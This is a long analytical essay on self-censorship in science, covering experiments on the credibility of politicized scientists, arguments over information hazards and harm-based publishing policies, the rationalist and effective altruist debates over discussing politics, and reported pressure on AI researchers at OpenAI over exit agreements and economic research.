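In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) asked 1,704 Americans to rate five invented scientists, each with a Twitter biography and a real tweet. Respondents found the politically neutral scientist the most credible. They rated the strong Republican 39% less credible, the strong Democrat 11% less, and the moderates on either side 7% to 9% less. Most of the penalty came from respondents in the other party. Democrats rated the strong Republican 60% less credible than the neutral scientist, and Republicans rated the strong Democrat 26% less credible.

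In a second task, each person saw either an economist who had tweeted about economic theory or one who had tweeted about new research on how certain policies harmed migrants' health, with no sign of that economist's party. Democrats rated the migration economist 8.6% more credible than the theorist, and Republicans rated the migration economist 12% less credible. When the biography also said "advocate for equality", Republicans' ratings fell by another 5%.

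A scientist can lose some people's trust by reporting a finding they dislike, but she gains trust from people who like it. In an audience split evenly between the parties, her average credibility would fall by less than 2%. An institute that needs Republicans to follow its vaccine advice would still have to worry about losing their trust. The experiment tested only a finding that suits the left, and each person saw only one economist. A researcher who published findings unwelcome to each side in turn might keep more of both sides' trust.

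Scientists themselves overestimate how much trust they lose by speaking out about politics. Alabrese and colleagues told 128 scientists how much people trusted scientists who kept quiet about politics, and asked them to guess the figure for those who didn't. The participants predicted that trust would be 30% lower, while the measured loss was 16.6%. PsyPost's *People consistently overestimate the social backlash of changing their political beliefs* describes a similar error among people who fear how their political allies would react if they changed their minds.

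Avoiding a subject can also reduce trust in scientists. In their 2023 paper on censorship, Clark and colleagues argue that people who think scientists suppress findings for political reasons may stop believing the findings they do publish. They add that if qualified researchers abandon a sensitive subject, extremists may be the only people left discussing it. Both claims are plausible, but the experiment they cite on trust, Zhang's, tested the effect of an endorsement, not censorship. In a better test, researchers would tell a random half of participants that a journal had rejected a sound study for political reasons.

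### Information that could hurt people

Some research could do far more damage than a loss of trust. Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper on information hazards describes several ways true information can cause harm. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus could help someone build it. Discussing even a well-known danger can be hazardous if it draws the wrong person's attention. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that his side had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

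The case for silence is strong when research could help someone make a deadly virus, because a single reader could kill thousands of people and few others need the details. But biologists can often study a virus and withhold only the dangerous parts. Politically dangerous subjects are also mostly dangerous in a different way. Critics of research on sex differences, for example, fear that it will make people treat women worse, not that someone will use it to build a weapon.

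In the late 1990s, the philosopher Philip Kitcher made the best-known argument that research can harm disadvantaged groups. He considered research into whether such a group's members are naturally less suited to certain roles. They would be worse off if people came to believe this, he argued, but would gain little from the opposite finding, because prejudiced people would not easily give up their beliefs. Kitcher also thought that people tend to overrate evidence for such claims. He concluded that researchers may have a moral duty not to pursue some questions.

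Suppose employers think there is a 20% chance the claim is true, and that a study is equally likely to support or contradict it. If the study supports the claim, their estimate rises to 40%. If it contradicts the claim, their estimate falls only to 15%. On average, the study raises their belief by 7.5 percentage points, even if the claim is false. If employers weighed evidence properly and also thought both results equally likely, the possible rise and fall would be the same size. The argument therefore depends on how biased the readers are, which is an empirical question.

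Kitcher opposed banning such research, partly because people would take a ban as a sign that the authorities were hiding the truth. Social pressure has the same drawback if outsiders know about it.

Silence may also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Moller, in *Dilemmas of Political Correctness*, argues that norms against insulting vulnerable groups have good aims and real benefits, but can defeat those aims by keeping useful facts out of the discussion. After a South Korean airliner crashed in San Francisco in 2013, some people suggested that a junior pilot's deference to authority had contributed to the crash, and commentators mocked the idea as a stereotype. The official investigation later found that the pilot's deference had probably contributed to his failure to abandon the landing. The mockery did not stop the investigators, but an airline too embarrassed to discuss the problem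 would have put its passengers, many of them Korean, at risk.

### Can editors predict harm?

Some journals now consider harm when they decide what to publish. In 2020 *Nature Communications* published a study reporting that young women scientists' later papers had more impact if more of their senior collaborators had been men. After the authors retracted it, the journal promised to pay more attention to potential harm. In 2022 *Nature Human Behaviour* went further, saying it might reject or retract articles that could undermine the dignity of human groups. Ethics boards already protect study participants, so these policies address what readers might do with the results. Clark and colleagues complain that the policies give editors great freedom to block good research that offends them.

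Such policies make sense only if editors can predict harm reasonably well. In a 1948 survey of American psychologists, 17% of the men and 25% of the women wanted to censor Alfred Kinsey's research on sexual behaviour. One thought his report was already corrupting "the young, the suggestible, the weak". Few psychologists would now defend censoring it, although the report may well have changed how people behaved.

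Clark, Graso and colleagues (2023) tested such predictions with 1,865 American adults in *Harm Hypervigilance in Public Reactions to Scientific Evidence*. In the first study, 983 people read excerpts from five real studies with potentially controversial findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Public May Overestimate Pushback Against Controversial Research Findings*. Participants overestimated how many others would support harmful responses, such as cutting a programme, and underestimated how many would support helpful ones, such as paying for more research. The errors were medium to large and persisted when people could earn money for accuracy. Those who overestimated harm the most were more likely to favour censorship.

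This is good evidence that people's fears about one another are exaggerated, but it doesn't show that publishing the findings is safe. Few people will admit in a survey that a study has made them want to discriminate. A small minority can also do a lot of damage, especially if it includes legislators. The participants were members of the public, and editors may be better or worse at predicting harm.

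Clark and colleagues propose forecasting tournaments on the harms of controversial research. Before a paper came out, editors and other forecasters would estimate the probability of events such as a state legislator citing the paper within two years to support cutting a programme. Organisers could then compute Brier scores and see who predicts harm well and whether editors usually overestimate it.

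A tournament like this could score predictions only about papers that journals publish. Editors would presumably reject the papers that worried them most, and nobody would learn whether those fears were justified. A legislator who cites a paper before cutting a programme might also have cut it anyway. The tournament would still be an improvement, because editors now get hardly any feedback on their predictions.

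### Whether politics makes people reason worse

Another reason to avoid politics is that people may think less clearly about it. In one experiment, Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of numbers and asked what it showed. In one version the numbers were about whether a skin cream cured a rash, and people who were good with numbers usually did better. In another version the same numbers were about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime, and people did better when the right answer suited their politics. The difference was about 25 percentage points for those bad with numbers and about 45 points for those good with them.

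The second finding, which alarmed many researchers because it implied that clever people are especially biased about politics, has not held up well. In a preregistered 2021 replication, Emil Persson and colleagues did not find that people good with numbers were more biased. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative American sample.

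Even the simpler finding, that people do better when the answer suits them, may not show that politics distorts their thinking. Someone who has read ten studies that found gun laws work has good reason to doubt an eleventh that found they don't, and to check its numbers more carefully. Most such experiments can't distinguish this reasonable doubt from wishful thinking.

A related fear is that evidence makes partisans more stubborn. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction saying Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and almost never found this effect. It may still occur among people with a lot at stake. In *When the Shot Backfires* (2025), Seetahul and Greitemeyer showed 1,576 people abstracts about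 violent video games. People who rarely played such games believed whatever the abstract concluded. When the heaviest players read that the games increase aggression, they became more convinced that the games reduce it.

Researchers' politics can affect their results too. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) examined 71 teams, with 158 researchers in total, that used the same European data to study whether immigration changes public support for welfare programmes. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it raised support, while teams that opposed it tended to find that it reduced support, mostly because they chose different countries and measures.

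This could be a reason for a community to avoid immigration altogether, since its members would probably mistake their politics for evidence. But avoidance protects reasoning only if both sides do it and nobody needs the answer. If the subject were risky for only one side, that side's teams would stay away while the others carried on. The remaining teams would mostly agree with one another, and readers would have no sign that different choices could have reversed the result.

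None of these experiments measured whether a group that had argued about politics later reasoned worse about other things. That effect would matter most to an institute that wants to protect its work on viruses.

### Self-censorship as an ordinary vice

Some political theorists think that some self-censorship is normal and even useful. Festenstein (2018), in *Self-Censorship for Democrats*, uses the term only when somebody holds back because another person or group has a troubling kind of power over them. By this definition, a man who doesn't mention his friend's bad singing is just being tactful. Festenstein calls self-censorship an "ordinary vice" that democracies should sometimes tolerate, because people are free to decide when to speak and because unrestrained speech can drive other citizens out of a debate. He leaves open how often unrestrained speech has this effect.

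In *Self-Censorship and Associational Life in the Liberal Academy*, Chamlee-Wright traces scholars' self-censorship partly to two things universities value, vigorous criticism and civility. She argues that it has both good and bad effects on academic discussion. A scholar who wants to do the right thing therefore has to work out which effect her silence will have.

Festenstein argues that silence can even help a group learn more. If a famous professor withholds her opinion until the end of a seminar, her students are more likely to say what they think. But she is only delaying her opinion, and she doesn't do it out of fear. The argument is also mainly about citizens, who mostly hold back opinions. When a scientist holds back a result, other people may have no way of getting it.

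### The exchange over inclusion

In *Censorship or inclusion?* (2024), Darlow and Gray, two researchers in New Zealand, replied to the 2023 paper on censorship. They objected that its proposals, such as opening journals' decisions to outside scrutiny, did nothing about the problems that make people worry about harm. They wanted the communities that researchers study to take an active part in the research. They also pointed out that a New Zealand survey cited in the 2023 paper had a very low response rate.

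In *Reply to Darlow and Gray*, Clark, al-Gharbi and colleagues (2024) conceded that the survey might overstate or understate self-censorship. They answered that outsiders often contribute useful insights, and that members of a community come under pressure too. Their example was the economist Roland Fryer, who is Black and grew up poor. When he found no racial difference in police shootings, colleagues told him that publishing the result would ruin his career, but he published it anyway.

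One case can't show whether involving communities usually reduces the pressure on researchers. It could well, for instance if local leaders who helped plan a study defended it against critics. But requiring their participation could also give them a veto over unwelcome questions. Al-Gharbi later described the criticism as an example of the paper's own subject, the justification of censorship as a way to help people. This is a little unfair, because asking to take part in research is different from asking to stop it.

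The reply's best point was that neither side had data on whether censorship does more good than harm.

### Weighing knowledge against trust, money and safety

To make that comparison, an institute would have to estimate what it would lose by avoiding a subject and what it would lose by studying it. Suppose it is considering a study of a popular drug treatment programme. There is a 30% chance that the programme doesn't work. If so, the study would persuade the government to switch to a better one, which would prevent 50 deaths. But there is a 50% chance that another team would discover the problem anyway. The expected cost of avoiding the subject is then

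0.3 × 0.5 × 50 = 7.5 deaths

If an unwelcome result led 20,000 people to ignore the institute's next vaccine warning, and one in 1,000 of them died as a result, there would be 20 deaths. A 30% chance of this outcome means six expected deaths, so the study is narrowly worthwhile. If the chance that another team would find the problem were 80% instead of 50%, avoiding the subject would lead to only three expected deaths, and the institute should avoid it. The institute should also avoid the subject if the study created even a 5% chance that angry legislators would close the institute, and closing it would cause 100 deaths.

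Researchers have measured some of these harms much better than others. They have measured lost trust in controlled experiments, but only in the first few minutes after people read something. Lost funding is fairly easy to count, as with the NIH grants terminated in 2025. For harm to third parties, there is evidence about what people expect others to do, but very little about what happens after publication.

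The value of the knowledge lost by avoiding a subject is still the hardest to estimate, so an institute that counts only the losses it can measure will tend to avoid too many subjects.

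## The dispute over political topics in the rationalist and effective altruist communities

Institutes that avoid a subject rarely publish their reasons, but two overlapping communities have argued publicly since 2007 about whether to avoid political topics. The rationalists, who gather mostly around the website LessWrong, study reasoning and probability and try to improve their own reasoning. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Members of both groups value forecasting, and many publish their probabilities and later check them against what happened. The two communities also produced much of the early work on the risks of advanced AI, so distortions in their judgment could affect people who now rely on that work.

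### The mind-killer norm

The dispute starts with Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007), a short essay by the AI researcher who later founded LessWrong. Yudkowsky thinks people treat political arguments as soldiers. Once they know which side they are on, they feel they must support every argument for it, and conceding a point to the other side feels like betrayal. He attributes this to evolution, because choosing the wrong side could get our ancestors killed. He cites no experiments, and later experiments have given mixed support to the idea that politics makes people reason worse.

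Yudkowsky's advice is quite narrow. He objects to a standard problem in AI which said that Quakers are pacifists, that Republicans are not, and that Richard Nixon was both, and asked whether Nixon was a pacifist. He argues that the example distracts students from the logic and may make Republicans feel unwelcome in the field. He recommends taking examples from outside current politics, or from the French Revolution if the point is about politics itself. But he says he isn't asking people to be apolitical. He calls politics "an important domain to which we should individually apply our rationality", and he tells anyone whose subject is political, such as attempts to ban evolution from schools, to discuss it but not blame a whole party.

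The norm that developed on LessWrong was broader. Members quoted the title to discourage political discussion in general, and moderators usually kept political posts off the front page, although people could still post them elsewhere on the site. In 2012 someone posted an essay called "'Politics is the mind-killer' is the mind-killer". Members also disagreed about what counted as politics. Some thought the norm covered only loyalty to parties and nations. One member found it odd that people expected to discuss what values a superhuman AI should have without ever reaching a political controversy.

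The difference matters for forecasting. A forecaster asked whether Congress will regulate AI will discuss the next election if she follows the essay, because the election is relevant. If she follows the broader norm, she may leave the election out and make the same mistake as the imaginary institute that forecast cuts to a vaccination programme without mentioning who might win power.

### Kolmogorov and Lysenko

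The best-known defence of keeping quiet is Aaronson's *The Kolmogorov option* (2017). Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century, worked in Moscow throughout Stalin's purges without publicly criticising the government.

The Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected Mendel's laws of heredity and claimed that farmers could change what a crop passed on to its offspring by growing it in the right conditions. Stalin supported him. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In 1948 the government effectively banned genetics, and the field began to recover only in the 1960s.

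Aaronson thinks that Kolmogorov was right not to pick fights he couldn't win. He argues that in a society like Kolmogorov's, many people already know the forbidden truth on some level, so a dissenter tells them little. The better the dissenter's argument, the more the authorities need to make an example of him, and each victim emboldens them. A scientist can do more good by building "fortresses of truth" in subjects that the authorities don't care about, and then waiting until the ideology is weak enough for many people to challenge it together. Kolmogorov founded schools for gifted children and quietly protected Jewish mathematicians, and he could hardly have done either if he had been sent to a labour camp.

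Kolmogorov wasn't always silent. One of Lysenko's followers had bred peas and reported that the results contradicted Mendel, who predicted three plants with the dominant trait for every one without. In 1940 Kolmogorov published a paper showing that the results varied about as much as chance would produce if Mendel was right. In a family of 12 plants, Mendel's law predicts an average of nine with the dominant trait, but seven or eleven would not be unusual. Lysenko replied that mathematics had no bearing on biology, and he kept his power for another two decades.

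In 1936, Kolmogorov joined other mathematicians in testifying against his former teacher, Nikolai Luzin. By many accounts, the police had threatened to expose Kolmogorov's relationship with another man. Aaronson presents this as the dark side of the strategy of keeping quiet. The authorities may demand more than silence from a scientist who depends on their goodwill.

One reader objected that many people died because of Lysenko's theories, whereas nobody died because people believed the wrong theory of the solar system for a little longer. Even a small chance of stopping Lysenko might therefore have been worth dying for. This is a fair objection, but Vavilov was famous around the world and opposed Lysenko openly, yet achieved very little. Kolmogorov could reasonably have thought his own chances were close to zero.

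A different problem arises if everyone follows his example. In Kuran's imaginary society of ten people, one person opposes the government whatever the others do. If that person also waits for a better moment, nobody else ever joins. Aaronson accepts that the moment may not come in a scientist's lifetime, but he doesn't say who should speak out first.

His own rules show how hard it is to apply the idea in a free country. He regards telling the truth as a central duty, but he tries hard not to hurt people's feelings or discourage anyone from entering science. When he isn't sure what is hurtful, he defers to his culture's leading intellectuals. This is considerate, but if those intellectuals enforce a taboo, he lets them decide what he may say. He makes an exception when silence would endanger things he cares about, such as free scientific inquiry.

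### Thunder before lightning

In *Kolmogorov Complicity And The Parable Of Lightning* (2017), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger popular in both communities, replies that this kind of silence does more harm than it appears to. He asks readers to imagine the most harmless falsehood possible, with governments, churches and funding agencies all insisting that thunder comes before lightning. Nothing depends on the claim, and even meteorologists don't much care about it.

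Nobody can announce that it is a pretence, so the authorities have to say they love the truth and have discovered that thunder comes before lightning. A curious student who believes them will expect them to welcome a correction. Alexander's real-life example is Leonid Kantorovich, a young Soviet mathematician who wrote to Stalin's government to explain how it could run the economy better and was lucky to survive.

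The damage then spreads beyond the original mistake. The most curious and honest people are the most likely to notice the mistake and mention it, so the authorities punish them first. Good teachers lose their jobs because they produce more such students. If people who doubt the official account of thunder also tend to believe in global warming, opponents of climate science can use that association to discredit the field. Careerists willing to swear that sound is faster than light take over the physics departments, and physicists end up with one speed of light for thunderstorms and another for everywhere else.

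Alexander argues that silence would be harmless only if everybody knew that the dogma was false, knew that everybody else knew, and so on, in which case it would no longer be a dogma. He still accepts silence as second best where nobody can get rid of the dogma. He wants people like Kolmogorov to build a "whisper network" that privately tells newcomers which official claims are false and which are dangerous to question. The network would also keep newcomers from overreacting, since someone who has just learned that one official claim is false may start to doubt the true ones.

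### Are real orthodoxies like the parable?

The first reader to comment on the parable objected that anyone can see that lightning comes before thunder, and that the false claim is of no use to the society that enforces it. The doctrines of medieval Christianity and Soviet communism were not so obviously false, and they had some use to the societies that enforced them.

The first difference weakens Alexander's claim that an orthodoxy destroys the best people. Suppose that ten careful and ten careless researchers study thunder, and that nine of the careful ones but only two of the careless ones reject the official answer. If the authorities dismiss all the doubters, one careful researcher and eight careless ones remain. Now suppose that the question is difficult, and half of each group rejects the official answer. Dismissing the doubters then leaves five careful researchers and five careless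 ones. The remaining researchers are no less careful on average, but the field is still seriously damaged, because it is half as big and has lost everyone who could have argued the other side.

If an orthodoxy is useful, its benefits have to be weighed against its harms. It might keep the peace between two religious groups, for example, and an outsider who attacks it may be taking sides in a conflict he doesn't understand. In the parable, the dogma does no good by assumption, so there is no benefit to weigh. But people who defend a useful orthodoxy have more to lose, and they may punish doubters more harshly. The same commenter noted that even a silly claim about thunder could help a king, because people who reject it may also doubt his right to rule.

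Soviet history only partly supports the parable. Lysenko's dogma wrecked genetics, but Moscow remained one of the best places in the world to do mathematics. In 1949 officials cancelled a conference meant to condemn modern physics, reportedly because physicists warned that it would harm the atomic bomb project. An orthodoxy may spread less easily into fields that the authorities need, which is roughly what Aaronson would predict.

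Alexander's older examples are also selective. He argues that Giordano Bruno, whom the Church burned mainly for his theology, could not have questioned the accepted astronomy without also questioning the Bible. But Copernicus questioned the same astronomy and was a church official all his adult life. Isaac Newton fits both essays well. He privately rejected the doctrine of the Trinity, told almost no one, and died rich and honoured.

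Mild forms of whisper networks already exist in some academic fields. For example, many of the China specialists surveyed in Japan had advised their graduate students to keep political sensitivity in mind. This advice protects the students, but outsiders who read only the published work still get a censored version.

### Leaving things out, and admitting it

Zack Davis, a programmer who writes for LessWrong, was more worried about the people who believe what a community publishes. In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (Davis 2019), he describes a society divided between Blues and Greens. Three facts about some issue seem to support the Blues, three seem to support the Greens, and three are neutral. In a Green city, anyone who reports more than one Blue fact for every three Green facts looks like a secret Blue and loses friends and promotions.

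Honest residents can still report all the Green and neutral facts and one Blue fact each. If three residents choose different Blue facts, the public eventually hears all nine facts, but it hears each Blue fact only a third as often as the others. Davis measures the quality of the city's decisions by entropy, which is largest when people hear every fact equally often. The score is 3.17 if nobody holds back, 3.03 for the honest but cautious residents, and 2.58 for Green partisans who suppress every Blue fact. Because entropy is a logarithm, the cautious residents' score is equivalent to hearing about 8.2 of the nine facts equally often, and the partisans' score to hearing six.

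By this measure, caution does surprisingly little harm. But the result depends on residents choosing different Blue facts. Frightened people would probably all choose the least offensive one, and the public would then hear only seven facts. The model also treats all facts as equally important, although the most dangerous one to mention may matter most. Davis warns readers to be sceptical of his assumptions, and says it would be embarrassing if he had unconsciously chosen them to make the problem look a certain size.

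Davis's main complaint is that a community can mislead newcomers about how candid it is. If it tells them to speak the truth even when their voices tremble, while its respected members quietly leave things out, the newcomers will take what they hear as the whole truth. Someone who knows how others select the evidence can allow for it, as with the reader of the 20 studies, so Davis wants people who filter their evidence to say so whenever they safely can. Doing this safely is hard because, as Loury pointed out, complaining about a taboo makes listeners suspect that the speaker wants to break it.

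### When someone says "you shouldn't say that"

A community also has to decide how to respond when someone objects that a true statement will cause harm. In Jessica Taylor's *dialogue on appeals to consequences* (2019), a charity claims to have saved 2,170 puppies from drowning for $1.2 million, or $553 each. Carter talks to former employees and calculates that it saved only 138, or about $8,700 each. Quinn replies that it is wrong to say so in public, because donors will give less to a good charity and more puppies will drown.

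Quinn's argument is circular. Whether the criticism does harm depends on whether the charity is good, which depends partly on how many puppies it saved. That is what Carter is trying to discuss. Each time he questions Quinn's reasons, she objects that his questions are harmful too, so they never get back to the number of puppies.

Taylor, a former AI safety researcher, wants people to stop using a statement's supposed consequences to argue about whether it is true. She doesn't conclude that people must say everything they know. Her characters agree that a community can make general rules forbidding certain subjects, such as other people's sex lives, after considering the consequences of each rule. Individuals can also decide to keep quiet.

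In a comment he later expanded into *Appeals to Consequences* (Kaufman 2019), Jeff Kaufman pointed out that the puppy example is too easy, because exposing a bad charity clearly does good. He imagined a researcher whose small study finds more autism among infants given a new vaccine. She should tell other researchers and the regulator and seek funding for a bigger study, but going straight to the newspapers may frighten parents away from safe vaccines over what is probably a fluke. A reply to Kaufman rightly added that the researcher should first become slightly less sure that vaccines are safe, since others may be hiding similar results, and only then decide whom to tell.

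Another commenter thought that Carter believed he was having a private conversation while Quinn believed it was public. This may explain much of the quarrel. People use LessWrong to think aloud, but journalists, donors and critics can read it too.

### Has it always been like this?

In January 2020, Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose design for digital money anticipated Bitcoin, asked LessWrong's readers whether conditions for honest discussion had always been so bad. He was alarmed by left-wing politics in his area, where Facebook groups banned people for questioning claims of oppression, and by reports of universities punishing professors. He also worried that his alarm came from bias, and said things might be just as bad on the right without his noticing.

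He was puzzled that hardly anyone else on the site had raised the subject. Other members might have been afraid to, or they might not have been worried. Silence fits both explanations, so he could infer very little from it. He couldn't settle the question with his own post either, because frightened people might not answer honestly.

Commenters disagreed. Some agreed that things were getting worse, and one quoted a Soviet-born professor who thought American campuses were more stifling than the USSR of the 1970s. Others mentioned the anticommunist purges of the 1950s or the campus violence of the 1960s. A man who had attended a very left-wing college and lived in a very left-wing city thought the concern was overblown. Another was shocked that so many people accepted that the problem was real. He wrote that partisans might simply be publicising a few bad incidents, and that the right response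 was to collect data.

He was right about the data, because people from different places were comparing their memories of different decades, and nobody could tell whether dissent had become more dangerous or just more visible. The later surveys of academics better measure how many people hold back their views, but they too started recently and can't show whether fear was less common in 1990.

### The review of The Bell Curve

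In November 2021 a pseudonymous member of LessWrong reviewed *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book about intelligence and social class by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray. The book is notorious mainly for its discussion of racial differences in test scores. The moderators kept the review off the front page, but some members thought this wasn't enough. Members argued mostly about whether the site should host such posts at all.

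One member wanted to ban posts about the book because he thought they could damage the reputation of AI safety research. LessWrong was closely associated with that research, and he had been invited to a forum for specialists after writing on the site. He estimated that a ban would affect fewer than five posts a year, and compared it with the existing norm against politics, which he thought had done no harm. He also stressed that he wasn't asking anyone to lie.

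His main opponent thought that open discussion brought people into AI safety. In his view, the field needs people who question everything, and many of them discover LessWrong because they are frustrated that they can't discuss politics honestly elsewhere, then learn about AI from other members. If they found the same fear of discussing politics on LessWrong, they might not stay.

Both arguments were about how many people the site would gain or lose, and neither side had figures. The first member said he had stayed for the quality of the discussion and didn't care about the topics. His opponent had stayed partly for the political content, and a third person had joined for much the same reason. The opponent suggested surveying people who had left or rarely took part, asking which posts put them off and whether they would come back if those posts disappeared. A survey would have been far more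 useful than more argument, though it would have missed people who had visited once and never returned.

One member made a more sophisticated argument for avoidance. He thought open discussion of such a book was bound to be a sham, because people with reputations to protect would hide unpopular views and readers would draw the wrong conclusion from what looked like a free debate. He thought it better to have no debate and to say openly which subjects were off limits. An acknowledged gap wouldn't mislead readers, and they could look for information elsewhere. This is a good answer to Davis's complaint about hidden filters, and it would also satisfy Taylor's demand for general rules.

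The reply was that avoiding one topic may leave gaps in the discussion of others. An author who can't cite a book has to leave it out of every question it bears on, and people may gradually learn worse habits of reasoning. Something like this may have happened with gun research, which declined well beyond the agency that Congress had restricted. But gun researchers depended on federal money, and nobody in the thread showed that the older norm against politics had damaged LessWrong's discussion of anything else.

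Members also disagreed about whether giving way would encourage more demands. One compared it to paying a ransom for a company's locked files, which may make sense for the company but makes the crime more profitable. The member who favoured avoidance thought critics were more like a bull charging at red cloth. In this view, critics had no strategy, so standing firm was pointless and members could discuss the topics elsewhere. Others answered that angry people do notice whether their anger works. Another member expected critics to find something else to be offended by, perhaps forecasts about technology.

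Experiments on trust offer some indirect evidence about the danger to AI safety. Trump supporters who learned that *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden lost a lot of trust in the journal but only a little in American scientists generally. By analogy, an offensive post might harm LessWrong far more than AI safety as a field. But the analogy is loose, because an endorsement by a journal's editors is very different from a book review by one member of a website, and AI safety was a much smaller field than American science.

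Avoiding the book probably does little direct harm to AI forecasts, because racial differences in test scores have almost no bearing on when machines will outperform people or who will regulate them. Party politics has much more bearing on these questions, so for forecasting, the old norm against discussing it, which almost everyone in the thread took for granted, was riskier than the proposed ban they were arguing about.

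Another exchange on LessWrong came closer to AI strategy. The member who had argued for a declared list of forbidden subjects said he believed that the prospect of advanced AI makes it less valuable to stop global warming, but he was willing never to argue for this. He expected many people to respond by rejecting the idea of advanced AI, and he cared more about their being right on that. His critic compared this approach to selling a soft drink and said it treated readers as customers to manage rather than people who could weigh an argument. Silence in this case would hide a conclusion he had already reached. Someone advising a government on climate spending would never learn that some AI researchers thought their forecasts were relevant to it.

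### Nick Bostrom's old email

In January 2023 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work on AI risk had influenced both communities, published an apology for an email he had sent to a mailing list in the mid-1990s. The email was about whether to state offensive things bluntly. As an example, he had written that Black people are less intelligent than white people, said he thought this was true, and then used a racial slur. He published the email himself after learning that somebody was searching the list's archives. Alexander had warned whisper networks about much this sort of leak.

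Bostrom repudiated the email and apologised for the slur. He also wrote about unequal access to education and health care, but left it to people with more relevant knowledge to say whether genes contribute to group differences. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the Effective Altruism Forum, publicly condemned his words. The forum soon had so many posts on the subject that it set up a separate thread for them.

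Some members thought the apology made things worse by treating the question as open. They argued that Black members would think their colleagues might consider them inferior, and that talented people would leave or never join. The movement was already in a weak position because the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its biggest donors, had collapsed two months earlier.

Others answered that nobody should have to give a verdict on a scientific question outside their field to remain in good standing. They argued that demanding a particular answer teaches people to state beliefs they haven't examined, and that this habit could spread to other subjects. Several also thought the Centre had condemned Bostrom to protect its reputation.

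Morris's model of the adviser supports part of the second argument, since outsiders learn nothing from an answer that every member has to give. But the critics mainly wanted to know that other members respected them, rather than to learn about genetics. A statement about equal worth can express that respect without settling any scientific question. This would not have satisfied everyone, since some critics thought treating the question as open was itself disrespectful.

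A few weeks after the debate, the forum's administrators gave posts about the community their own section, separate from posts about subjects such as malaria or AI, partly because such arguments had been crowding out other topics. Politics had taken up a great deal of members' time, whether or not it made them reason worse, which fits one of Yudkowsky's worries quite well.

### Looking for a test

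Most of the evidence in this dispute is argument and personal testimony. People who feel strongly about censorship or prejudice are more likely to write long posts than people who have thought little about either, so the posts can't show how common any experience is. They are better evidence of how silence might mislead a community than of how often it does.

The communities survey themselves regularly, but the results don't settle the dispute. In Rethink Priorities' 2022 survey of effective altruists, roughly three quarters placed themselves on the left or centre-left and only about 3% on the right. This suggests which opinions members might hesitate to express, but not whether they do. In 2012 a LessWrong member tested whether politics really was "the mind-killer" and described the test as inconclusive in the title.

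Some members of these communities have also forecast political events very well despite the norm against discussing politics. Alexander scored his yearly predictions for much of the 2010s, including many about elections and wars, and they were generally well calibrated. Samotsvety, a forecasting team with close ties to effective altruism, won a tournament on technology and international security run by Georgetown University researchers.

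But these forecasters had chosen to think about politics. The norm probably does more harm, if it does any, among people who forecast AI and leave politics out. A researcher could collect their old forecasts, separate the questions that depended on who held office from those that didn't, and compare their errors on each set with those of political forecasters who knew less about AI. If the AI forecasters did worse only on the political questions, that would count against the norm, although the cause might be their technical background instead.

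## Pressure on AI researchers from employers, funders and governments

The LessWrong members who argued about *The Bell Curve* were mostly risking their reputations. Many AI researchers have more at stake, because they work for the companies that build AI or depend on a few donors. Since 2024, some have said that employers, funders or officials made certain subjects dangerous. In most of these cases, the other party gives a different account.

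### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within days OpenAI told most former employees that it was releasing them from the promise.

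The secrecy clause probably did the most to mislead outsiders. Suppose 50 researchers leave a company and ten of them think it is reckless. A reader who hears no complaints, and doesn't know that anyone paid for the silence, will reasonably guess that few of the 50 were worried. Goldberg's conditions for trusting silence don't hold here, but the reader can't know that.

About two weeks after the release, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the companies to drop such agreements and let staff discuss risks in public. People seem to have spoken once the threat was gone, although Kokotajlo, one of the 13, had never signed the agreement and would probably have spoken anyway. Six of the 13, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, withheld their names, which suggests they feared consequences beyond those in the agreements.

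Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI (AI that matches people at most intellectual work). He also said that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. The company had written in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons, so a fall in publications wouldn't by itself show that he was right.

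### Economists and unwelcome findings

A company that sells AI also has a commercial interest in what economists say about jobs. In December 2025, WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cited four anonymous sources who said OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. They said this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company.

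OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope, and that the team covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote in an internal memo that the company should talk about hard subjects. But he added that because OpenAI also puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes" and to build solutions.

Both accounts could be true. A manager can enlarge a team and ask it to write more about remedies, and an economist who wants to study job losses may experience this as pressure to do something else. Kwon's position is reasonable for a company, but it could distort what the public learns. If economists hold each unwelcome finding until someone has a remedy for it, the public will hear last about the problems that nobody can solve.

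An unpublished result is a greater loss when no one else has the data to reproduce it. A British economist could take up an abandoned American study of pay gaps, and any economist with access to payroll records can check whether young programmers are losing their jobs. But only OpenAI has the full record of what people ask ChatGPT to do at work, so if its economists don't publish a result from that record, no one else can.

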